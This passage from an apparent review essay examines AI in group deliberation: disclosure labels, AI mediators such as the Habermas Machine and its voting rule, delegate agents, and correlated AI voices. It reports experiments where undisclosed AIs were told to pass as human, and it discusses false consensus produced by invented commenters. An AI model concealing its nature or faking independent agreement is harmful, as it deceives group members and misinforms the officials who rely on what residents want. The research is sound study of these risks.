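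The gap is less negligible than the reported p-value of 0.57 suggests, because that value seems to include a correction for comparing several labels at once. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.20.

The loss looks slightly larger when measured by group. The "Moderator" added 2.0 arguments and the "AI Moderator" added 1.2, a difference of 0.8. If each version had about 104 groups, an estimate based on the number of participants, the 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from roughly 1.7 fewer arguments with the "AI Moderator" to 0.1 more.

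In the participant versions, adding "AI" raised the effect by 0.08, which supports the conclusion that the label is harmless. The average change across the two roles is therefore almost exactly zero, with a 90 per cent interval of about 0.07 in either direction. That would pass an equivalence test with bounds of 0.1, but those bounds are generous because the bot's average effect in Study 2 was only 0.107. A change of 0.07 would be two thirds of that effect.

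Averaging may also hide a real difference between the roles. Without the AI label, the moderator's effect was 0.24 standard deviations larger than the participant's. When both carried the label, the gap was 0.08 and no longer significant. Perhaps the title "Moderator" gives authority to a person but not to a machine. If so, disclosure would reduce an AI moderator's influence more than an AI participant's.

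The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The two gaps differ by 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.01 to 0.33, so the difference could be due to chance. Orange highlighting may explain part of the moderator's advantage, but it does not explain the change between the labelled and unlabelled versions, because both moderators had it.

### What the experiments could not detect

The label could matter only to members who would otherwise have taken Alex for a person. Vuk and colleagues do not report checking how many did, and there were several clues that Alex was a machine. In the published excerpts, the human members have names that look like surnames, such as Hubbard and Morales, while the bot has a first name. Every message from Alex opened with the same words and arrived on schedule. The undetected AIs in Yan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had instructions to chat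 casually and make spelling mistakes. If most members guessed that Alex was a bot, the label added little, and the experiments are weaker evidence about concealment than the names of the versions suggest.

Another difficulty is that the groups were discussing AI itself. An AI that says AI is more reliable than humans may seem to be promoting itself, and one that warns about misdiagnosis may seem unusually candid. People who like AI could also have trusted Alex more for being one, while sceptics trusted it less, leaving little change on average. These effects would not occur in the same way in a discussion of school closures. The researchers note that views on AI in health care were still fairly open and that a more polarised topic might give different results.

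The discussions also lasted only ten minutes, which many participants complained was too short. Members saw at most three messages from Alex and had no time to form a relationship with it or discover that it had misled them. They did not have to reach a decision. Someone who exchanges views with an unlabelled AI for weeks and votes on the outcome has more reason to care whether it is an AI.

Vuk and colleagues contrast their result with the AI penalty that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found in their survey of Germans. The two findings are compatible because the chats included only people who had already agreed to take part in a paid study. A label could deter some people from joining a discussion even if it doesn't change the discussion itself.

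### Labels in group games

Two experiments randomly assigned labels in live groups doing tasks other than deliberation, and their results conflict. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, players whom others saw as AI earned about 18 per cent less. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no such disadvantage when groups contributed to a common fund.

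The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, which was labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token contributed therefore returned 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it and 1.5 to the group, so each player had a reason to hold back while others contributed.

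People responded mainly to how much the group had contributed in the previous round and to their own earlier contributions. The label made no significant difference. Unlike Vuk and colleagues, the researchers ran an equivalence test, which indicated that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens (about 0.24 standard deviations) in either direction. They chose these bounds after registering the study, which weakens the test somewhat, but it is still better evidence that any effect is small than a non-significant result alone.

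Players in the common-fund game saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the supposed AI had done. In the bargaining game they could identify each player and make a worse offer to a particular one. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that a label matters less when people cannot trace actions to individuals. A chat is more like the bargaining game in this respect because every message has a name attached, while a consensus tool that shows only vote totals is more like the common fund.

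### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate is someone a group asks to argue against its prevailing view. People in this role often sound insincere, and they may become unpopular for it, whereas an AI has no standing in the group to lose. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that takes this role. Members who are afraid to disagree openly can also message the chatbot privately, and it rewrites their point and posts it to the group as its own opinion.

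Much the same team then tested the idea in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). They put 96 Korean adults into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had 20 minutes to choose whom to promote in one task and which contractor to hire in another. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the junior believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus. Every group did one task without AI and one with it.

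In half the groups, the AI posted only its own counterarguments, about once every eight messages. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages. Everyone knew an AI was taking part, but only the junior knew about the private channel. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales. Psychological safety here means feeling free to disagree without being punished.

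| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | With the junior's messages relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI argued on its own account, and one said its dissent made them feel less alone in disagreeing. So an openly labelled AI can apparently help a dissenter feel supported. But it gave the juniors little power, since about 80 per cent of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

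The private channel was meant to protect juniors but made them feel worse. They watched the group dismiss the arguments they had sent through the AI and could not defend them without revealing whose they were. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. Seniors' ratings barely changed. With only 12 juniors in each half of the experiment, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

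This design disclosed that an AI had posted the message but hid the fact that a person in the room held the view, the reverse of the usual concealment problem. Seniors could therefore disregard a view that they would have had to answer if a colleague had voiced it. A notice that the AI "may pass on members' views" would have corrected this without naming anyone, although in a group with only one junior it might have identified the author.

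An operator might remove the AI label so that the group takes the dissent seriously. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* gives a reason for caution. In that experiment with 905 people, psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower, and discussion quality 0.86 lower, in groups of two humans and one undisclosed contrarian AI than in all-human groups. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59. These main results held after controlling for how well participants had recognised their AI teammates.

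The labelled devil's advocate did not noticeably reduce psychological safety when it voiced only its own counterarguments. People may tolerate constant disagreement more easily from a machine than from a supposed colleague, so a label would help an AI in this role. But the labelled AI asked gentle questions, while the undisclosed one doubted and dismissed people's suggestions, which could explain the difference in psychological safety equally well. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to present the same contrarian AI as an AI in some discussions and as a human colleague in others.

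### An AI that prepares members before they meet

An AI can also help a group without speaking in its discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, letting police use live facial recognition in public, or requiring work from people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

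After reading about the policy, participants spent seven minutes alone on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Participants then joined a text discussion with two others who had done the same activity.

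The researchers scored each discussion on a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which gives higher scores to messages that justify a position, respect other people's arguments and look for common ground. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, so about 62 per cent of them did better than the median control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than those that had watched the video.

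Preparing with the chatbot had a benefit of 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed, but made no detectable difference in groups without opposing views. This makes sense if the chatbot mainly helps by getting people ready for objections.

The same language model ran the reflection chats and scored the discussions, so it might favour the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand. They report good agreement, but independent human scoring of whole discussions would be more convincing.

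The chatbot also affected opinions before anyone met. Thirty per cent of the people who used it changed their rating of the policy during the seven minutes, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far from their starting positions, and in similar directions. This is some evidence that the chatbot led people to change their minds sooner, but not to reach different views. Opinions within groups also drew closer together during the discussion, most of all among people who had used the chatbot, although the researchers did not report a direct test of that difference.

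Nobody in the discussion can mistake this AI for a fellow member, so its messages do not need a label. Members may still want to know what instructions it had, because a chatbot that asks one side harder questions could influence a whole group before the discussion starts. They may also want to know who used it. In the experiment, all three members of a group had prepared in the same way, but on an open forum some people would arrive with objections that an AI had helped them rehearse, and the others would have no way to tell.

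## AI that drafts a group's common position

Li and colleagues' chatbot finishes its work before a group meets. An AI mediator starts after the members have stated their views, and drafts a common statement for them. Members are unlikely to mistake the mediator for another member, but if they adopt its statement, they endorse wording that a machine chose, so they have reason to ask how it chose that wording.

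### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-studied AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, presented in the journal *Science*. It combines two language models. A generative model writes possible group statements, and a much smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank them. *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer that draws on the article and its supplement, sets out the steps:

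1. Members read a question such as "Should voting be compulsory?", rate how far they agree, and privately write an opinion of three to ten sentences.
2. The generative model reads the opinions, usually five of them, and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. The reward model reads one member's opinion and one candidate at a time, and scores how likely that member is to prefer the candidate. The scores give a predicted ranking for each member.
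4. The software counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots, and one candidate wins this simulated election.
5. The machine repeats the process until it has four winners. Members rank these four themselves, and the software counts their real ballots by the same rule.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and members rank those too.
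7. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one, and say again how far they agree with the original position.

A session on one question takes about 15 minutes, and members never address one another. Human mediators call this a caucus, where each party speaks only to the mediator. Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that a caucus frees people from worrying about how others will judge them but gives them less chance to build trust and empathy.

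The researchers trained the generative model on statements that earlier participants had rated above 5 out of 7 on average, and the reward model on earlier participants' rankings of sets of four statements. When they removed parts of the system, the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly groups endorsed the result. The small reward model predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model with no special training for the task.

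### A small election

Suppose five residents are considering whether their town should close its high street to cars. The generative model has written three statements instead of 16. "All week" would close the street every day, "Weekends" would close it on Saturdays and Sundays, and "Pavements" would keep it open but widen the pavements. The reward model predicts how much each resident would like each statement, here on a scale from 0 to 10.

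| Member | All week | Weekends | Pavements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Carl | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Dina | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Ewa | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time using only the order in which each person ranks them. "All week" beats "Weekends" by three votes to two and beats "Pavements" by the same margin, while "Weekends" beats "Pavements" by four to one. A statement that beats every other one wins, so the group's draft is "All week", although Dina and Ewa strongly dislike it. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories and measures the strength of each chain by its narrowest win.

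If the software instead chose the statement with the highest average, "Weekends" would win. If it chose the statement that leaves the least satisfied member happiest, "Pavements" would win. Tessler and colleagues describe a predecessor of the Habermas Machine for which researchers explored rules ranging from the first kind, which they call utilitarian, to the second, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. So the same five opinions can produce any of the three statements, depending on a rule that members never see.

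One argument for ignoring the size of the scores is that nobody can be sure Asha's 9 and Dina's 7 are comparable. Another is that averaging rewards exaggeration. If Asha, Ben and Carl wrote more hostile opinions about weekend closure, so that the model predicted 5 for each of them instead of 8, the average for "Weekends" would drop to 5.0 and "All week" would win. The *Habermas Machine* explainer gives two reasons for using the Schulze method. It is robust to strategic voting, and adding near-copies of a candidate does not change the outcome, which is useful when a single model writes all 16 candidates.

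The result also depends on the predictions. If the reward model wrongly ranked "Weekends" above "All week" on Carl's ballot, "Weekends" would beat both rivals and win. Language models may make more of these errors for people who write in non-standard English. When members rank the four finalists themselves, they can overrule a bad prediction, but only if the statement they prefer is among the four.

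Members also cannot vote for a statement that nobody drafted. If "All week" had not been on the list, "Weekends" would have won without any resident changing their mind. The 2024 system prevented the generative model from proposing the same text twice but did nothing else to ensure that the candidates covered the group's range of opinion.

### What the evaluation found

Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56 per cent according to Zaghouani (2026) in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. The human mediators had no training and came from the same pool as the participants, so the experiments do not show that the AI writes better statements than a professional mediator. The AI was only about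 as good as the untrained mediators at bringing group members closer together.

The preference reflects the text alone only if participants did not know which statement came from the AI. If they knew, their ratings would also reflect their opinions of AI, and ratings of bias would be the most likely to be affected. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, people saw ChatGPT as less biased than another participant even though the messages were identical. Zaghouani therefore recommends that future comparisons hide the mediator's identity, and that researchers tell participants afterwards and check whether the disguise worked. But a blind test cannot show how people would receive the same statement in an assembly that openly used an AI mediator, where some might trust it more for its apparent neutrality and others might reject it.

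Groups were less divided after using the machine than before. The explainer reports no such convergence among people who saw one another's opinions without a mediator, which suggests that the drafting and voting had an effect of their own. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a talk by two of the researchers, reports Tessler as saying that opinions shifted only slightly, and barely at all on deeply entrenched issues.

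An AI mediator that changes a group's opinions could push them toward its own biases. The researchers checked whether any slant in the statements was related to how members' beliefs changed. They found no statistical relationship, though they could have missed a small one.

They also measured how much weight the statements gave to each side. They used text embeddings, which represent passages as points in space so that similar meanings lie close together, to see where each group statement lay between the majority's opinions and the minority's. The first statements reflected the two sides roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more than its proportional share. One likely reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. In the high street example, Asha might write "looks good" while Ewa explains that her mother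 cannot walk from the car park, and the revision would then add an exemption for disabled drivers. Asha, Ben and Carl might consider that a fair concession to win Ewa's support or an unfair advantage for her, but they cannot judge it unless they know that it happens.

An experiment on the predecessor system shows how a mediator could also give some members no weight. Bakker et al. (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences*, sometimes built a statement from only part of a group without telling anyone. The excluded members were more likely to dissent from it. This is good evidence that the statements depended on what people wrote. It is less reassuring about oversight, because members who disliked a statement could not tell from it whether they had been excluded or fairly outvoted.

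### What "an AI wrote this" leaves out

The label "written by AI" would be true of all three high-street statements, whichever rule had chosen between them. It might discourage some people from taking part, given the AI penalty, and it would give others a reason to check the text for invented claims. But the useful information about a mediator is the process behind its statement, which the label leaves out. Ewa would not learn from it why the group's statement goes against her, and the excluded members in Bakker et al.'s experiment would not learn that their opinions had never reached the machine.

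Members first need to know the system's objective, because it affects how they should read the text. The Habermas Machine searches for wording that the group will endorse, not for a policy that would work or even one that says anything definite. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. A member who knows this can ask whether the group has settled its disagreement or the smooth wording only avoids it.

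The selection rule decides whose view prevails, and it is also the easiest part of the system to disclose. Tessler and colleagues describe it as a transparent lever, which designers could set to amplify minority voices if they wished. Zaghouani would make several such levers explicit by scoring each candidate statement as follows:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

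Endorsement is members' predicted support. Coverage measures how closely the statement matches each cluster of opinion in the group, and diversity does the same for minority clusters only. Erasure measures how far the statement omits critiques that people have flagged as important. Setting the four weights is a political choice. With only α above zero, the system would optimize only for endorsement, while a high δ would protect objectors even if that made the statement somewhat less popular. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and representatives of the participants agree on limits for the weights before the discussion begins and sign them as a "deliberation constitution".

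The system could also show members their predicted rankings during the session, as Tessler and colleagues propose, so that they can correct any errors. Carl would see that the model had placed "Weekends" above "All week" on his ballot. This would be a more effective safeguard than a general notice that the system makes mistakes, because Carl is best placed to spot this one.

Finally, members may want to trace each sentence of the statement to something one of them wrote. In an example session from the supplement, five people considered compulsory voting. The machine wrote that the government should instead invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which none of the five had suggested. This may have been a good compromise, and Tessler and colleagues argue that common ground often requires framings that go beyond what anyone first wrote. But a reader of the final statement would assume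 that the idea came from a member.

Zaghouani proposes software that would reveal such cases. It would split a statement into clauses of about 10 to 25 words or word fragments and score how closely each clause resembles each member's contribution. Similarity can mislead, since two people may make the same point independently, so the software would also run a knockout test, removing one contribution and generating the statement again to see whether the clause changed. A member could then ask what their contribution had influenced, or why a clause was there, and receive an estimate with a margin of error. However, language models often word the same answer differently from one run to the next, so a clause may vanish by chance. A convincing test would have to repeat each removal several times.

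People could challenge what they found. In Zaghouani's imagined deliberation on transport, 12 of 200 participants want better access for disabled people, but the draft offers only "inclusive design". One of the 12 challenges the clause because they mainly wanted vehicles that take wheelchairs. The software offers alternative wordings and logs the change. Each person would have three challenges per round, with more for members of small clusters. If a fifth of active participants objected to a statement, the group would have to reconsider it.

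Nobody has yet tested this design, and it has drawbacks. Linking clauses to contributions could expose people who wrote candidly because they expected privacy. Zaghouani also leaves open whether seeing the links would raise or lower participants' trust. A simpler alternative comes from Tessler and colleagues' plan for large groups. The machine would draft a statement for each of 100 virtual tables of ten residents, combine those statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. Anyone could compare their own table's statement with the combined statement at the next level. But if two people at every table shared a view and every table's statement left it out, a view held by 200 people would be missing from the next round.

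Disclosing the rules could help members manipulate them. Tessler and colleagues accept that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere opinions, and that some users could learn to influence it after repeated sessions. Secrecy gives limited protection, though, because people with the strongest interest in the outcome are the most likely to learn the rules by trial and error. Elections face the same risk, and voters still know how officials will count their ballots.

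### Whether agreement is the right aim

Disclosing an objective does not justify it, and several critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong one. Its designers named it after Jürgen Habermas because, they say, he proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that they misread him. For Habermas, people in a good-faith discussion must be open to agreement, because someone who only wants to impose a position is bargaining or manipulating. This openness is a condition of the discussion, not its goal. Habermas has called consensus "unattainable". A group may deliberate well and find that its members' positions are irreconcilable, but on Palomo Hernández's reading the machine would then have failed.

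Zaghouani reports a similar objection from Alessandro Volpe, who holds that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as a way for people to exercise their autonomy in communicating with one another.

Palomo Hernández also objects to how little the participants do. Each person writes twice and ranks twice, always alone, and never has to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. The machine searches for the text that best satisfies people's existing preferences, whereas deliberation should let them ask what their preferences ought to be.

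Palomo Hernández calls this logic utilitarian, referring to the predecessor's averaging rule. The description fits the later system less well, since the Schulze method can reject the statement with the highest average, as it did in the high street case. But the underlying complaint still holds, because every voting rule counts preferences without making people give reasons.

In a 2026 paper, a version of which appeared in August 2025, Tessler and colleagues defend against this kind of criticism, though they do not reply directly to these critics. They use "common ground" in a sense from linguistics, to mean the things people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A statement of common ground can therefore record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Members might also accept an outcome they dislike because the process was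 fair. The machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise, amend or reject.

In principle, this answers the charge that the machine has no room for disagreement. In practice, the system will produce a frank account of a dispute only if members rank it above a vaguer text that everyone can accept, and its training does not separately reward frankness. The defence is weaker against the complaint that participants never argue. According to The GovLab, when an audience member at the 2025 talk asked whether the system helps people reason together or merely refines the agreement they already have, Tessler conceded that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and pointed to hybrids that keep elements of ordinary discussion. The change in members' opinions suggests that they learned from one another's views, but they learned from a summary and could not question the people whose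 views it summarised.

The criticism affects how a group's statement should be described to people who read it later. A council might be given the high-street text as "what residents concluded after deliberating together", which would overstate what happened. A more accurate description is that an AI drafted several statements from five residents' written opinions, and this one won their ranked vote. The council should also be told that two of the five were strongly opposed.

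### Drafts that people must rate

A similar method can also be used for fact-checking. On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Tessler and colleagues cite early evidence, from 2025 work by De, Bakker and two colleagues, that a tool similar in spirit to the Habermas Machine can improve these notes.

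Unlike a group statement, an AI-drafted note makes a factual claim that raters can check against its source without knowing whether a person wrote the note. A label would still help them decide what to check, since a language model can invent a convincing source. But the main protection is that people must approve the note before anyone else sees it. This protection would weaken if AI accounts could also rate notes, because approval would no longer show that people with opposing views had agreed. A platform that labels AI-drafted notes would therefore also need to keep undisclosed AI from rating them.

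### Delegates that deliberate for people

On Habermolt, a public platform, AI agents replace people in both drafting and voting on a consensus statement, and they work while their users are away. Each agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. At intervals the user has chosen, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks other agents' proposed statements and may add one of its own. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winner and recalculates the result whenever anything changes. By May 2026 it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

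The platform's count can include rankings that no person or agent chose. When an agent adds a new statement, the agents that have already voted have not ranked it, so the platform places it in the middle of each of their rankings until they next return. If 50 agents have voted and a fifty-first proposes a statement, 50 of the 51 rankings of that statement are defaults. Someone who reads the current "consensus" would need to know this to judge how much support it has.

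Users can edit the memory, the opinions and the rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows each user the action that another AI rates as most likely to misrepresent them. *Habermolt* reports that of the 91 people whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic, which gives some reason to doubt that leaving an opinion unchanged means approving of it. Correcting the memory affects only future opinions, so mistakes in past deliberations remain until the user finds and changes each one.

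The platform's developers also used data from ten deliberations to compare ten ways of producing a consensus statement. Two AI judges read each agent's profile and opinion and decided whether a statement represented that agent better than a simple AI summary did. They also rated each statement from 1 to 5 for how specific and usable it was.

| Method | Preferred to the simple summary (judge 1 / judge 2) | Usable as policy (judge 1 / judge 2) |
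|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own voting system | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One AI summary with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

*Habermolt* concludes that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly usable. The first judge's verdicts support this, but the second judge found the specific statement almost as representative as the one that won the vote, so the trade-off is less certain than the paper suggests. The comparison does show that adding one instruction can turn a vague statement of principle into something close to a plan, which is a reason to disclose a mediator's instructions as well as its voting rule. But the representation figures show only how well AI judges thought the statements fitted AI-written profiles and opinions, and the people concerned did not say whether the statements represented them.

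Everyone who uses Habermolt knows that the agents are AI, so disclosing this again would add nothing. However, readers cannot assume that the person behind an opinion has seen it. The platform could mark each opinion to show whether the agent wrote it from memory, wrote it after an interview on the topic, or obtained its user's approval. It could also report how many of the rankings behind a consensus fall into each group. Policymakers could then tell whether 50 people had endorsed a statement themselves or had agents endorse it for them.

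## Homogenised opinion and false consensus

Fifty AI delegates may endorse a statement because the fifty people they represent would, or because one language model wrote all fifty opinions. The reason for agreement is similarly uncertain in any discussion with several AI participants, and readers cannot account for this if they do not know which participants are AI.

Critics often warn of homogenisation, a narrowing of the range of opinions, arguments or wording in a group. People use the word for developments that differ in their causes and harms.

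### Convergence, narrowing and false agreement

Opinions converge when members end up closer together than they began. Groups often want this, and the Habermas Machine's designers counted reduced division within groups as a success. Convergence is harmful when members move for reasons other than the merits of the arguments, for example because they defer to a majority or have heard mostly one side. Agreement at the end of a discussion also doesn't necessarily show that opinions converged much, since members may never have been far apart, as *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out about deliberation among AI agents.

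The range of arguments and wording in a group can narrow while opinions remain divided. Suppose that half of a town's residents support a new bus lane and half oppose it, but everyone argues about journey times and nobody mentions that the lane would remove the loading bay outside the pharmacy. The residents are still divided, but they know less about the decision than if someone had mentioned the loading bay. Shared wording does little harm in itself, since a group needs common terms, but it becomes harmful when a stock phrase replaces details that only some members know.

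*Argument Collapse* (2026) found this sort of narrowing in AI-written essays on public debates. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, the AI essays shared a hedged overall position and omitted a point human writers had made, that the industry's lack of demographic diversity leaves it with blind spots. They also contained some arguments that no human had raised, so AI can add new points to a discussion even if it would be a poor substitute for the people in it.

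False consensus is an appearance of wide agreement produced by voices that are not independent people. It can occur without anyone changing their mind. If a campaign posts 200 comments in favour of the bus lane under invented names, the council sees a large majority, though residents may be as divided as ever. This is harmful even when the policy is good, because it misinforms the council about what residents want and residents about one another. It can also lead to real convergence if people adjust their views to fit the supposed majority.

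### Why ten comments can count for two

Wide agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose that a council uses n comments to estimate residents' average support for the bus lane. Each comment differs from the true average by some error, and the errors have a variance of σ². When the errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the variance of the average comment is σ² ÷ n. When each pair of errors has a correlation of r, they cancel less:

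variance of the average = (σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

A smaller number of independent comments would give an average with the same variance. That number is:

effective independent voices = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula in this way for AI agents that vote on an answer. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already presented the underlying idea in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this smaller number is often remarkably low.

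Ten comments with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent voices. A hundred such comments count as 1.98, and the total never exceeds 2 however many are added, because the formula approaches 1 ÷ r as n grows.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI systems that share a model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product labels for online shops. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across different families. The panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

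Using models from different companies may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Scored against the majority view of 100 human annotators, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset, so people's errors are correlated too, but less so. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of these. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

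These tests had reference answers, but many policy questions have no agreed answer, so the correlations may not carry over exactly. The formula also measures how much support a set of comments shows, not the quality of their reasons. Ten comments from one AI could make ten good points that a group ought to consider, but they would be very weak evidence that ten people agree.

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues found in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) that giving AI agents different characters does not make them independent for long. They assigned 25 agents different roles and opposing initial views, then had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. When the same agents instead spent ten rounds rereading only their own earlier replies, the variance in their opinions fell by an average of 44 per cent. Groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every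 agent that still held a position was on the same side, so these groups had not settled on a compromise.

The models were small, and Fadel and colleagues stress that their results concern language models rather than people. The results still suggest a risk for delegate platforms such as Habermolt. If delegates for people with opposing views drift to one side, the delegates' agreement is weak evidence that those people would have agreed.

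### Naming a shape with more and more AI members

Human groups that include AI may behave differently from groups of AI agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of AI members in groups of 24. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and each wrote a one-sentence description of the figure without seeing their partner's. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned the human players more money. The researchers told participants that any partner might be human or AI, but did not label the AIs or say how many there were.

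At the end, the researchers used text embeddings to measure how similar the members' descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

| AI members out of 24 | Similarity of final descriptions | Difference from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The group with three AIs agreed more closely than the all-human group, largely in the humans' language. The AIs tended to move further towards the humans' initial language than the humans moved towards theirs, although with only three AIs this difference was not significant. In the groups with 8 and 12 AIs, people moved further towards the AIs than the AIs moved towards them, but the members did not settle on a shared description. With 18 AIs, the members agreed again, this time in the AIs' language.

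The content of the agreement also changed. The group with three AIs settled on descriptions of something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares. The first group's descriptions scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 for comparisons with real creatures, objects or scenes, and the second group's scored 0.05. The two groups had similar levels of agreement, so a measure of consensus alone would not have shown this difference.

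The AIs had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less between rounds. A person who met several of them kept reading much the same sentence from apparently separate partners. In further groups with eight AIs, Chen and colleagues instructed the AIs either to keep their own wording or to adopt their partners'. AIs told to keep their wording reduced agreement by another 9.6 per cent and had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. Those told to adopt their partners' wording had less influence and did not significantly change the level of agreement. When the researchers used a weaker model instead, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725, so making a group one third AI does not always reduce agreement.

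After the game, participants looked back at nine of their rounds. For each, they said whether they thought the partner was human or AI and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was 0.46 points lower for partners they took for AI, after adjusting for features such as how similar the two descriptions were. In the group with 18 AIs, people were instead 0.88 points more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. Yet people in that group agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three AIs did.

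Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding an AI's identity suppresses a protective human tendency. Their experiment does not establish this, because they asked participants only afterwards who they thought was an AI. A participant might have disliked a description first and then attributed it to an AI, which is plausible given how poorly people recognise undisclosed AI. Testing whether the belief itself causes resistance would require assigning identity labels at random, as Godazgar and colleagues did in their bargaining game.

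The study was also small, with one group per condition. The five groups had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 human participants, and the reversal at 75 per cent is based on the group of six. Members of a group influence one another, so each group is closer to a single result than to several independent ones, and another group with eight AIs might have turned out differently.

The task was far from deliberation. Players earned money for matching their partners, exchanged no reasons and gave up nothing important when they replaced "rabbit" with "triangle", whereas a tenant who drops an objection to a rent rise gives up much more. The participants came from Chinese universities and wrote in English. It was probably a second language for most of them, which may have made the AIs' fluent phrases more attractive. The experiment shows how a bloc of similar voices can take over a group's language, but not what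 share of AI participants it would take for this to happen in a citizens' assembly.

### When AI made human contributions more varied

A study by Chakraborty and colleagues shows why uniform AI text does not necessarily make people's contributions more uniform. In a simulation, AI agents continued real Reddit discussions. The human comments had an average similarity of 0.225, compared with 0.541 for generic AI agents and 0.458 for agents with different personas. On Moltbook, whose agents run on many models, the figure was 0.321. Mixing models may therefore add more variety than giving one model many personas, although the Moltbook discussions also covered different topics.

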